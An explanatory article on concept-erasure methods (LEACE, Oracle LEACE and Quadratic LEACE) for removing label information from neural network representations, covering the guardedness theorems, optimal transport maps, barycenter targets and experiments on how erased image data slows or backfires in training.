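# Quadratic LEACE: erasing class-conditional means and covariances from representations

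## Linear concept erasure and what it leaves behind (2023)

Quadratic LEACE (QLEACE) is a method for concept erasure, which means editing data so that a certain family of classifiers can no longer predict a chosen label from it. QLEACE dates from 2025 and extends least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues (2023) derived in *LEACE* for linear classifiers, the simplest family. LEACE gives all classes of examples the same mean, and QLEACE also gives them the same covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Most features of QLEACE, including its guarantee and its problems, have simpler counterparts in LEACE.

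### Representations, labels and probes

A representation is the vector of numbers that stands for an input in a neural network, such as the raw pixels of a photograph or the few hundred activations that the language model BERT computes for a sentence. A label is a property of the input, such as the gender of the person in a biography. To find out whether a representation contains the label, researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector alone.

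Probes often succeed, and the information they find tends to be spread across many coordinates. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts gender from BERT's embeddings. The best coordinate, number 211, gave above 77% accuracy on its own. But a probe that used every coordinate except 211 still scored above 92%, so deleting that coordinate does not remove the gender information.

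One reason to erase a concept from a representation is fairness, since a classifier cannot use a protected attribute that its input no longer contains. Another is to find out what a model relies on, which can differ from what it encodes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a résumé screener that represents an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. A probe would detect gender in this model but could not show whether the score depends on it. Erasing gender and checking whether the scores change gives better evidence, provided the erasure damages nothing else.

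### Linear guardedness and the equal-means theorem

Let X be the representation and Z its label, which takes one of k classes. A linear predictor computes a vector of k scores, b + AX, where b is a constant vector and A is a matrix of weights. A loss function L penalises scores that fit the true class badly. A predictor that ignores X can still lower its expected loss by always giving the same well-chosen scores, such as ones that reflect how common each class is. The lowest expected loss it can achieve this way is the natural baseline.

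A representation *guards* a label against a class of predictors when no predictor in the class achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. *Linear guardedness* means that this holds for linear predictors under every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores, including cross-entropy.

Belrose and colleagues proved that X linearly guards Z exactly when every class has the same mean vector, so comparing the class means is enough to verify the property without checking infinitely many predictors and losses.

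One direction takes a few lines. Let p_j be the share of class j, m_j its mean, and m the mean of all the data. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class j, then, the average loss is at least the loss at the class's average score, which is b + Am_j because the predictor is linear. If all the class means equal m, this gives

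E[L(b + AX, Z)] ≥ Σ_j p_j L(b + Am_j, j) = Σ_j p_j L(b + Am, j).

The right-hand side is the expected loss of always predicting b + Am. This constant prediction cannot beat the best constant prediction, and neither can the linear predictor.

For the converse, cross-entropy alone is enough. Take two classes, coded 0 and 1, and start from the best constant guess with all weights at zero. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(X, Z), the negative of the covariance between representation and label. If that covariance is not zero, a small step along it lowers the loss, and the constant guess was not optimal after all. Covariance and class means are two views of the same quantity, since for each coordinate i and class j

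Cov(X_i, Z_j) = p_j (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]),

where Z_j is 1 for members of class j and 0 otherwise. Every class has positive probability, so the covariances all vanish exactly when the class means all agree.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser and only approximately on new data, with an error that grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the sample size. The guarantee also concerns expected convex loss, so other measures, such as how well a score ranks members of one class above members of another, can behave differently.

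### The LEACE formula

Suppose the edit is affine, r(x) = Px + b. Let C be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and the class indicators. Then the covariance after the edit is PC, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when P sends every column of C to zero. Plenty of matrices do that, including P = 0, which destroys the data. LEACE is the choice that moves the data least, measured by the mean squared distance between r(X) and X:

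r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − m).

Here W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WC. (If some direction has no variance at all, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) The formula reads from right to left:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by W. This is *whitening*: afterwards the data vary equally in all directions, and no two coordinates correlate.
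2. Apply Q, which picks out the part of the whitened vector lying in directions that covary with the label. Two classes give a single direction; k classes give at most k − 1.
3. Multiply by W⁻¹ to return this part to the original units, and subtract it from x.

Whitening the data, projecting those directions out and then unwhitening gives the same result. If the data already have zero mean and identity covariance, whitening and unwhitening do nothing, so LEACE simply removes the concept direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) shows.

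LEACE projects in whitened space because an orthogonal projection in the original space can change the representation more than necessary, even though it finds the nearest point on a given subspace. Belrose and colleagues give a small example. Let X₁ and Z be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ is correlated with Z. An orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero, for a mean squared edit of 2. Replacing X₂ with X₁, which is correlated with it, also removes all information about Z, but with a mean squared edit of only 1. Guardedness determines which directions the edit must collapse but not where the points land, and LEACE uses the correlations among coordinates to keep the points close to where they started.

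The same formula is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, not just the Euclidean one. Fitting it requires labels, but once m, W and Q are known, r is a fixed function of x that works on unlabelled examples.

### What LEACE did to language models

The fairness test used BERT embeddings of short biographies, each with a profession and a gender. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings, the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in the rate of correct recognition, averaged over professions, fell by more than half, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports an even smaller reduction with LEACE, from 14.20 to 12.12 points across all 28 professions,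 without refitting.

This is partly because LEACE equalises the means of men and women overall, whereas the gap compares men and women within a profession. He and colleagues proved that when a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute correlate, no edit can equalise the two attribute groups' means both overall and within each task class while keeping a linear signal for the task.

To test whether BERT relies on part of speech, Belrose and colleagues erased it (noun, verb and so on, 18 tags) from one layer at a time. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly fits a linear probe and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and the tags could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. Erasure with LEACE had a mild effect on BERT's word predictions up to layer 8 and the largest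 effect at layer 11, although linear probes predicted part of speech most accurately from earlier layers.

They then erased part of speech at every layer of larger models, fitting the erasers in order from first to last. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by frequency alone. Missing grammar alone can hardly explain a loss that high. Some of the damage presumably comes from feeding the network vectors unlike any it processed in training, so Pythia's figure probably overstates how much the model depends on part of speech.

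### Oracle LEACE

LEACE is the smallest edit among affine functions of x. If the label of each example is also available at the moment of editing, a smaller one exists. Belrose and colleagues call it Oracle LEACE. The recipe is to run a linear regression in the unusual direction, predicting the representation from the label, and subtract what the regression predicts, adding back a constant so that the overall mean stays put. For class labels the regression's prediction is just the class mean, so an example of class j becomes

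x′ = x − (m_j − m).

Every point in a class shifts by the same vector, which moves the class mean to the common mean. With two classes of equal size, each class moves by half the difference between their means, according to a blog post from EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind LEACE.

A one-dimensional example shows why oracle LEACE can change a representation less than LEACE does. Suppose two equally common classes have means −1 and +1, each with variance 1. An observed value of 0.8 might be a typical member of the upper class or a high member of the lower one. LEACE doesn't use the point's label, so it treats both cases alike. The only affine function of x that equalises the class means is a constant, so LEACE maps every point to 0, for a mean squared change of 2. Oracle LEACE uses the label to shift each class by one unit so that both means are 0. This preserves all the variation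 within the classes and gives a mean squared change of 1.

A second post from EleutherAI covers an intermediate case. It derives the best edit when r may be any function of x, including a nonlinear one, but may not use the label. This edit requires the probability of each class given x, which is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

Oracle LEACE requires the label and uses it to edit each class differently, so it can add information about Z, which a fixed function of x can never do. Suppose the original values are whole numbers and the class means differ by 0.6. After the edit, one class has values ending in .3 and the other in .7. No linear predictor can use this difference, but a flexible network could learn to read the fractional part and identify the class every time. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on data edited with Oracle LEACE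 often extracted the concept *better* than networks trained on the original data. It advised using Oracle LEACE only for frozen models, which cannot adapt to the artefacts, and ordinary LEACE elsewhere.

### Equal means, unequal variances

Another example has a single coordinate x and two equally common classes. Class A has mean 0 and variance 1, and class B has mean 0 and variance 9. The means are equal, so C = 0, the projection Q is zero, and both LEACE and oracle LEACE return the data unchanged. By the theorem, no linear predictor can improve on a constant guess.

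The classes are nonetheless easy to tell apart. The average of x² is 1 in class A and 9 in class B. If both classes are Gaussian, the best rule is to answer B whenever x² exceeds about 2.47, which is right 74% of the time. With ten such independent coordinates, the same kind of rule applied to the sum of squares is right about 99% of the time, and real representations have hundreds of coordinates. Even a linear classifier does slightly better than chance, since answering B whenever x exceeds 1.57 is right 62% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, because counting errors is not a convex loss, but it shows that the claim "no linear classifier can detect the concept" depends on how detection is defined.

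The classes can be told apart by their second moments, the averages of products of coordinates. If x² is treated as an extra coordinate, its mean differs between the classes, so a quadratic predictor, which is linear in x and x² together, beats the constant guess. Equalising the class covariances as well as the class means would prevent this, and *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the equal-means theorem to this case.

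Trained networks show the same gap. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE inside a vision model during training, a refitted linear probe did little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe recovered the concept almost perfectly, and the class covariances still differed. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much of the concept remained in 39 combinations of language model and concept. After LEACE, a newly trained nonlinear probe scored on average 18.6 percentage points above always guessing the majority class. Also removing the leading differences in covariance, a partial quadratic correction, cut this margin roughly in half, to 8.9 points.

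Belrose and colleagues noted that erasers built with one kernel (a device for making linear methods nonlinear) transfer poorly to other kernels. They conjectured that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no tractable edit could defeat every nonlinear predictor and leave the data useful. Quadratic predictors are a much smaller family, and erasure against them has an explicit target, which is to give every class the same mean and covariance matrix.

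## Matching means and covariances by optimal transport (2024 to early 2025)

QLEACE relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving its points as little as possible on average. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI and Oregon State University originally used it on images to study which statistics a network learns first. They gave one class of images the mean and covariance of another and observed how networks classified the result.

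### The distributional simplicity bias

Their hypothesis was the *distributional simplicity bias*, which holds that a network distinguishes classes by low-order moments, such as means and covariances, early in training and uses higher-order moments only later. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) proposed it in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* after comparing networks trained on real and synthetic images. They fitted a Gaussian to each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and sampled synthetic training images from these Gaussians. The synthetic images have the correct class means and covariances but none of the photographs' higher-order structure. For about 50 training steps, a convolutional network trained on them classified real test photographs as accurately as an identical network trained on real photographs.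 When the synthetic images came from a diffusion model and were more realistic, the two networks were equally accurate for about 2,000 steps.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect this. Suppose we write a network's loss as a Taylor series around the average input. Averaging over the data turns each term into a moment of the data multiplied by a derivative of the loss. Terms of order n are divided by n!, so the low-order moments probably dominate at the start of training. If the terms past second order are negligible, the average loss on a class depends only on that class's mean and covariance. This argument motivates the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because it assumes that the higher derivatives are reasonably well behaved.

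### Moving one class onto another

If a network relies on means and covariances alone, it should classify aeroplanes as birds once the aeroplane images have the mean and covariance of the bird images. Let class a have mean m_a and covariance matrix S_a, let class b have m_b and S_b, and let R_a be the symmetric square root of S_a, the matrix that gives S_a when multiplied by itself. The edit is

T(x) = A(x − m_a) + m_b, with A = R_a⁻¹ (R_a S_b R_a)^½ R_a⁻¹.

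The map subtracts the class mean, multiplies by A, and adds m_b. The new covariance is A S_a A, which equals S_b.

Other matrices would also produce S_b. For example, one could whiten class a and then multiply by the square root of S_b, but this usually rotates the points as well as stretching them, so it moves them further than necessary. A is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so it only stretches or shrinks the data along perpendicular axes. Whether or not the classes are Gaussian, T gives class a the mean and covariance of class b with the smallest possible mean squared movement. When both are Gaussian, T also turns one distribution into the other, which makes it the optimal transport map between them.

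Belrose and colleagues flattened each image into a vector and computed a map from each class to every other class. They then measured how often networks at many stages of training assigned the edited images to the target class. Guessing would score 10%, and an edit with no effect should score far less, because the network would usually recognise the original class. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2 assigned over 40% of the edited images to the target class after 2^10 of 2^16 training steps, so means and covariances strongly influenced its decisions at that point. The influence faded with more training, and by the end the networks often chose the target class less than 10% of the time.

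Each of these maps sends one class to one other class, whereas QLEACE sends all classes to a common target. The 2024 paper does not mention QLEACE, which first appeared in the 2025 paper by Quirke and Belrose.

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) used the same map to steer language models, which means changing their activations to carry a different property. They moved the representations of men's biographies onto those of women's and then trained a linear classifier to predict profession. With BERT, the gender gap in how often the classifier recognized a profession correctly (a root mean square over 28 professions) fell from 0.155 to 0.093, while accuracy dropped from 79.9% to 78.5%. LEACE reduced the gap to 0.137, and matching the means alone reduced it to 0.141. With Llama 2 7B, the gap fell from 0.143 to 0.085, compared with 0.133 for LEACE.

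Matching covariances as well as means did not always help. When Singh and colleagues moved tweets in Standard American English onto tweets in African-American English, matching the means alone reduced the bias of a sentiment classifier about as much as matching both. In text generation with GPT-2, the share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with matched means and to 9% with both matched. The text also became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 24.7 to 28.0 with matched means and to 30.7 with both.

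### Guardedness against polynomial predictors

Moving one class onto another already equalises their means and covariances. Using this for erasure requires knowing what equal means and covariances guarantee and, when there are several classes, which shared mean and covariance to choose.

A polynomial predictor of degree N computes each class score as a constant plus a weighted sum of products of up to N coordinates. Degree 1 gives the linear predictors that LEACE guards against. Degree 2 adds squares, such as x₁², and pairwise products. Quirke and Belrose generalised the equal-means theorem to every degree, and their proof closely follows the linear case in both directions.

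If all moments up to order N are the same in every class, so is the average score vector. As before, Jensen's inequality then rules out any improvement over a constant guess for every loss that is convex in the scores.

For the converse, suppose that a constant guess is already the best polynomial predictor of degree N. No small change to its parameters can then lower the expected loss. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the score for class j when j is the true class, and h the slope when it is not. Let p be the share of class j, and M any product of up to N coordinates. Changing the constant term and changing the weight on M give two conditions:

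p g + (1 − p) h = 0

p g E[M | class j] + (1 − p) h E[M | other classes] = 0.

Using the first equation to replace p g in the second leaves

(1 − p) h (E[M | other classes] − E[M | class j]) = 0.

M must have the same average inside and outside class j if h is never zero and does not depend on which other class is the true one. Cross-entropy meets both conditions because its h is the probability that the predictor gives to class j.

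For N = 2, the moments are equal exactly when the means and covariances are equal, because the covariance matrix is the matrix of second moments minus the products of the means. The theorems also apply to cubic and higher-degree predictors, but the number of moments grows quickly with the degree. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 coordinates, so its third moments form an array of about 1.9 trillion numbers. Belrose and colleagues estimate that storing this array would take nearly eight terabytes.

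### The common target

All classes must have the same mean and covariance, but the theorems don't specify which. Quirke and Belrose chose the mean and covariance that minimise the mean squared distance between the original and edited examples.

The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest mean squared movement that turns one into the other. The *Wasserstein barycenter* of several distributions is the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared distance from them, much as an ordinary mean minimises the average squared distance from a set of numbers. Here the weights are the class shares p_j. If the classes are Gaussian with means m_j and covariances S_j, the barycenter is also Gaussian. Its mean is m, the overall mean of the data, and its covariance S is the only positive definite solution of

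S = Σ_j p_j (R S_j R)^½, where R is the square root of S.

Since S appears on both sides, QLEACE finds it by repeated approximation, with an algorithm from Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*. It starts from any positive definite matrix. At each round, R is the square root of the current guess, and the next guess is

R⁻¹ [Σ_j p_j (R S_j R)^½]² R⁻¹.

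Each round computes the transport maps from the current guess to all the classes, averages them, and applies the average to the guess. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues proved that for Gaussians this always converges to the right covariance if at least one class covariance has full rank. In their simulations it converged quickly, even in high dimensions. When all the classes vary along the same principal axes, one round starting from the identity matrix is enough. The target's standard deviation along each axis is then the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations.

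With the target known, each class gets its own map:

T_j(x) = A_j(x − m_j) + m, with A_j = R_j⁻¹ (R_j S R_j)^½ R_j⁻¹,

where R_j is the square root of S_j. This is the 2024 map with the common target in place of class b. If the class covariances are equal to begin with, each A_j is the identity matrix and QLEACE reduces to the shifts of Oracle LEACE.

The formula for Gaussians also gives the smallest edit for photographs and activations, which are not Gaussian. This is because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is always at least the distance between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances. For any candidate shared mean and covariance, any edit that gives class j these statistics must move the points at least as much as the Gaussian formula predicts, and the affine map moves them by exactly that amount. The smallest edit for each candidate is therefore the same size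 as it would be for Gaussian classes, so the same candidate is optimal.

After editing, the classes share a mean and covariance, but their distributions can still differ in shape. The distributions become identical only if the classes were Gaussian or were affine copies of one another in a suitable sense.

Fairness researchers had already used a common target of this kind. In *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, Xu and Strohmer (2022) used affine transport maps to move the data of different demographic groups to a "pseudo-barycenter", which coincides with the true barycenter when the groups are Gaussian. They wanted predictions that do not depend on group membership, and they edited both the model's inputs and the outcome it learns to predict. QLEACE edits only the inputs. Quirke and Belrose also added the link to polynomial predictors, which specifies what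 an adversary can no longer do.

### An example in one dimension

Take two equally common classes. Class A has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and class B has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The common mean is 0. In one dimension the barycenter equation says that the target's standard deviation is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. The target variance is therefore 4, although the average of the two variances is 5. The maps are

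T_A(x) = 2(x + 1) and T_B(x) = (2/3)(x − 1).

A member of A at 0 and a member of B at 4 each lie one standard deviation above their class mean, so both move to 2, halfway between them. Xu and Strohmer describe the barycenter the same way, as matching points that hold similar positions in their own groups and replacing the matched points with their average.

A point z standard deviations above its class mean moves by 1 + z in class A and by −(1 + z) in class B. The mean squared movement is 2 in both classes. The table compares this edit with others of the same data.

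| Edit | Class A afterwards | Class B afterwards | Mean squared edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle LEACE | mean 0, s.d. 1 | mean 0, s.d. 3 | 1 |
| QLEACE | mean 0, s.d. 2 | mean 0, s.d. 2 | 2 |
| Shared variance of 5 | mean 0, s.d. 2.24 | mean 0, s.d. 2.24 | 2.06 |
| Moving A onto B | mean 1, s.d. 3 | unchanged | 4 |
| LEACE | always 0 | always 0 | 6 |

Oracle LEACE moves the examples a smaller mean squared distance than QLEACE, but it leaves the variances at 1 and 9, which a quadratic predictor can exploit. The other edits all stop quadratic predictors but move the examples farther than QLEACE does by the same measure. Moving one class all the way to the other gives twice the mean squared distance of moving both halfway. If 90% of the examples belonged to class A, the shared distribution would be closer to A's, with mean −0.8 and standard deviation 1.2.

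In any number of dimensions, the mean squared distance that QLEACE moves representations is the sum of two parts. The first is the weighted average squared distance from the class means to the overall mean, which is 1 here and is the whole mean squared distance for Oracle LEACE. The second is the average total variance of the classes minus the total variance of the target, here 5 − 4 = 1. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues showed that the target's total variance is below the classes' average unless the class covariances are all equal, so QLEACE reduces the average variance within classes whenever those covariances differ.

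If the classes have different shapes, their higher moments can still differ after the edit. In the same example, suppose class A takes only the values −2 and 0, with equal probability, and class B is Gaussian. The means and standard deviations are the same as before, so the maps are too. After the edit, A takes only the values −2 and 2, while B is Gaussian with variance 4. The first three moments agree, so no quadratic or cubic predictor can beat a constant guess. But the average of x⁴ is 16 in class A and 48 in class B, and a predictor of degree four can use this difference.

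### Data, computation and labels

The derivation assumes that every class covariance has full rank. If a pixel is black in every image of one class but varies in another, the first class has no variance in that direction, and no fixed function can create variation from a constant value. LEACE avoids this problem by using a pseudoinverse, which works because LEACE only has to remove variation.

Each class also needs more examples than there are dimensions for its estimated covariance matrix to have full rank, because an estimate from n examples has rank at most n − 1. A reliable estimate needs many more. This was one reason Belrose and colleagues built CIFARNet, a dataset of 200,000 images at 64 × 64 pixels in ten classes. Each class has 20,000 images for 12,288 dimensions, or about 1.6 images per dimension. They stabilised their estimates with *shrinkage*, which pulls a noisy covariance matrix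 towards a simpler one. A map built from shrunken estimates does not equalise the sample covariances exactly, so an eraser that used shrinkage would achieve only approximate guardedness, even on the data used to fit it.

Memory use grows with the square of the number of dimensions, d, and computing time with its cube. One CIFARNet covariance matrix has about 151 million entries and takes up roughly 600 megabytes in 32-bit precision. A QLEACE eraser for ten classes stores ten matrices of this size. PyPI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)* gives a LEACE eraser's storage as proportional to d times the number of classes, which is about 123,000 numbers here. Doubling the height and width of the images would multiply the memory by 16 and the computing time by 64. At 64 × 64 pixels, the most expensive second-order procedure in the 2024 paper took 65 seconds on one graphics processor and cost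 about two cents, and the transport maps took less time. QLEACE must also search for the barycenter, which requires a matrix square root for every class in every round. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the memory and computing time are negligible.

The PyPI page for version 0.2.4 of EleutherAI's concept-erasure package describes LEACE, and a post by EleutherAI points to a separate class in the code repository for Oracle LEACE. Both erasers are linear, and neither source describes a quadratic one. An existing implementation of the class-to-class map is easier to find. Singh and colleagues used the one in the Python Optimal Transport library.

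The most restrictive requirement is a label for every example, including new ones at the time of use. Singh and colleagues had the same problem with steering, so they predicted the label. For the biographies they trained a small neural network that identified gender with 96.8% accuracy, and for toxicity they checked which class mean an activation was closer to. An eraser that used predicted labels would apply the wrong map to misclassified examples, and the class covariances would no longer match exactly. Even with correct labels, an edit that depends on the label can add information about it, as with Oracle LEACE.

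## Training networks on erased data (February 2025)

According to the distributional simplicity bias, networks first learn to tell classes apart by their means and covariances. If so, equalising those statistics across classes should make a dataset harder to learn. Quirke and Belrose tested this by erasing class information from image datasets and training new networks on the edited images. They compared LEACE, QLEACE and two approximations of QLEACE. One, approximate label-free QLEACE (ALF-QLEACE), applies the same projection to every image. The other adjusts the pixels directly by gradient-based optimisation.

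### Datasets and networks

The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a collection of photographed digits. On all three, Quirke and Belrose trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which treat an image as a plain list of numbers, and LeNets, small convolutional networks with a matching number of parameters. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2. They varied the networks' width and depth and averaged the results over five random seeds.

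A badly tuned network also learns slowly, which could be mistaken for an effect of erasure. To avoid this, the researchers scaled the networks with the maximal update parametrisation, which lets settings tuned on a narrow network carry over to wider ones. Their optimiser needed no learning-rate schedule fixed in advance, so they could train each network until it converged. They also cropped and flipped the images at random. Both operations are linear, so they cannot restore differences in means or covariances that an eraser has removed.

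### Measuring difficulty by description length

Their main measure of difficulty was prequential minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov introduced for comparing probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). "Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the idea to Dawid (1984) and Rissanen (1978).

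Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of t₁ labels without compression, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K classes. Both of them then train the same network on that block. Alice uses the network's predictions to compress the second block, they retrain on both blocks, and so on. The total cost is

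t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

where p_i is the probability that the network trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels. Each term in the sum is the network's cross-entropy loss on data it has not yet trained on. The total therefore corresponds to the area under the curve of validation loss against training-set size, which is how Quirke and Belrose describe their measure. A low MDL means that a network learns the labels well from few examples.

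A probe's accuracy does not always show how much data it needed to learn a task. Voita and Titov trained one probe to predict parts of speech from the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, and another to predict tags they assigned to words at random. The first was 93.7% accurate and the second 96.3%. But the parts of speech took only 173 kilobits to transmit, compared with 302 for the random tags, because the probe needed less data to learn them.

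MDL combines performance at every dataset size, so it can hide what happens with the most data. Quirke and Belrose therefore also reported the final loss of networks trained on the whole dataset.

### Results for LEACE and QLEACE

LEACE increased both MDL and final loss for every model and dataset. The effect varied little with width or depth. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not reduce MDL on either the original or the edited data, so the difficulty does not seem to come from a shortage of neurons.

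QLEACE generally slowed MLPs and LeNets more than LEACE did. On CIFAR-10, the slowdown tended to be larger for deep MLPs with ReLU activations and for shallow ones with GELU or SwiGLU. CIFARNet was an exception, as all the MLPs with two or three layers ended up learning the edited images better than the originals, an effect Quirke and Belrose call *backfiring*.

QLEACE also backfired on Swin and ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10. Early in training, it slowed them more than any other eraser, as the simplicity bias would predict. After about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), their loss fell sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Swin's MDL was still higher than on unedited images and close to its MDL with LEACE. Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the long period of high loss before the drop. ConvNeXt's MDL was lower with QLEACE than with any other eraser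 or on unedited images.

The table gives MDL for CIFAR-10, using the base size of each architecture. Before erasure, z-scoring rescaled each colour channel of each pixel to have mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers are MDL values, although Quirke and Belrose's caption calls them increases in MDL. If they were increases, the control column, which is for unedited data, would be zero.

| Architecture | Control | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
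|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 ± 0.05 | 8.49 ± 0.10 | 8.94 ± 0.14 | 10.02 ± 0.08 | 11.41 ± 0.00 |
| LeNet | 5.62 ± 0.02 | 6.59 ± 0.28 | 6.83 ± 0.11 | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 8.68 ± 0.24 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 ± 0.09 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 4.92 ± 0.05 | 5.37 ± 0.02 | 1.67 ± 0.20 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 ± 0.03 | 9.00 ± 0.13 | 8.67 ± 1.20 | 9.29 ± 0.06 | 9.08 ± 0.13 |

For the MLP, QLEACE raised MDL by 4.27, about three times as much as LEACE. The results did not vary between seeds, as we would expect if these networks never improved on a constant guess. For ConvNeXt, QLEACE cut MDL to a third of its original value. LEACE performed less well here than in the other experiments. It raised ConvNeXt's MDL by only 0.11, which is within the margin of error, so its effect on z-scored images varies by architecture and is not clearly present in all of them.

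The slowdowns are also hard to interpret as evidence about which statistics networks learn first. QLEACE makes the images visibly harder to recognise, and this distortion could itself slow learning. Training on images with an equally large edit that left the class differences intact would help separate the effect of distortion from the effect of erasing those differences, but Quirke and Belrose report no such training runs.

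### How QLEACE adds information

QLEACE can backfire because it uses the label to choose how to edit each image. For example, suppose a pixel can be black (0), grey (0.5) or white (1), and these values occur in different proportions in two equally common classes.

| Original value | Share of class A | Share of class B | Edited value in A | Edited value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 40% | −0.066 | 0.052 |
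| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 1.066 | 0.948 |

Classes A and B both have mean 0.5, but A has variance 0.125 and B has variance 0.2. QLEACE gives both a variance of 0.160 by stretching A's values away from the mean and pulling B's towards it. After this, no quadratic predictor of the class can achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess.

But the classes are now much easier to tell apart. Before the edit, the best rule was to answer A for grey and B for anything else, which was right 65% of the time. After the edit, every value except 0.5 belongs to only one class, so the best rule is right 90% of the time and is wrong only on grey pixels from class B. The pixel's Shannon information about the label, which measures how much it reduces uncertainty for an observer with unlimited ability, rises from 0.07 to 0.70 bits out of a possible 1.

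Even a quadratic rule becomes more accurate. Answering A whenever (x − 0.5)² exceeds 0.26 is right 75% of the time, since it identifies all of class B and half of class A. As in the linear case, this is consistent with the guarantee because accuracy is not a convex loss. The average of (x − 0.5)² is 0.160 in both classes. A's black and white pixels score 0.06 above the threshold, and its grey pixels, which are equally numerous, score 0.26 below it. Accuracy depends only on how many answers are right. A convex loss also depends on how far the scores are from the threshold, so the large errors on the grey pixels cancel any gain from the black and white ones.

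Whole images can carry similar marks. Every pixel has a minimum and maximum value, so the original images all lie inside one high-dimensional box. QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class, so each class ends up in a differently slanted box. Quirke and Belrose suggest that a flexible enough network could use these shapes to classify the images. Whole-number pixel values could also leave a different trace in each class, as in the Oracle LEACE example. The experiments did not establish which of these marks, if any, the networks used.

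EleutherAI had already observed backfiring with Oracle LEACE. QLEACE stretches each class as well as shifting it, so it can leave more varied marks in the data. Neither method can edit a new photograph without its label, so a network that had learned to rely on the marks would not find them there.

The loss may have fallen so late because the marks are complicated but highly predictive. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as minimising the length of its rule's description plus the length of the labels' description given that rule. The rule's description has a fixed length, while the labels' description grows with the number of examples, so a complicated rule reduces the total only when there is enough data. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with small watermarks. The watermarks helped predict the labels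 but came from a bank of random patterns that a network had to memorise. The features that networks used at each dataset size matched the theory's predictions. This is only an analogy for QLEACE, since the theory concerns the number of examples, whereas Swin and ConvNeXt improved after repeated passes through the same examples.

### ALF-QLEACE

ALF-QLEACE treats every image the same way, so, like LEACE, it cannot add information about the label. The method first applies LEACE to equalise the class means. It then reduces the differences in covariance one direction at a time:

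1. Compute each class's covariance matrix and subtract the average of these matrices.
2. Find the class and direction with the largest difference in variance from the average.
3. Project that direction out of every image.
4. Recompute the covariances and repeat.

A projection never increases variance in any direction, so removing a direction for one class cannot increase the largest difference for another. But each round removes a dimension, and the differences in the remaining directions stay.

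For example, suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1, 4 and 2 in class A and 9, 4 and 1 in class B. The first round deletes the first coordinate, where the variances differ most. The third coordinate's variances still differ slightly, so a second round would delete it too, leaving only the second coordinate. Stopping after one round keeps more of the data but also some of the quadratic information.

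In Quirke and Belrose's experiments, ALF-QLEACE raised MDL only slightly, and in most cases less than LEACE alone did, even though ALF-QLEACE begins by applying LEACE. Removing directions in which the classes differed apparently made the images easier to learn. Quirke and Belrose suspected an effect like data augmentation, in which altered training images help a network learn. The deleted directions tend to have high variance, so deleting them evens out the variances, which might help training.

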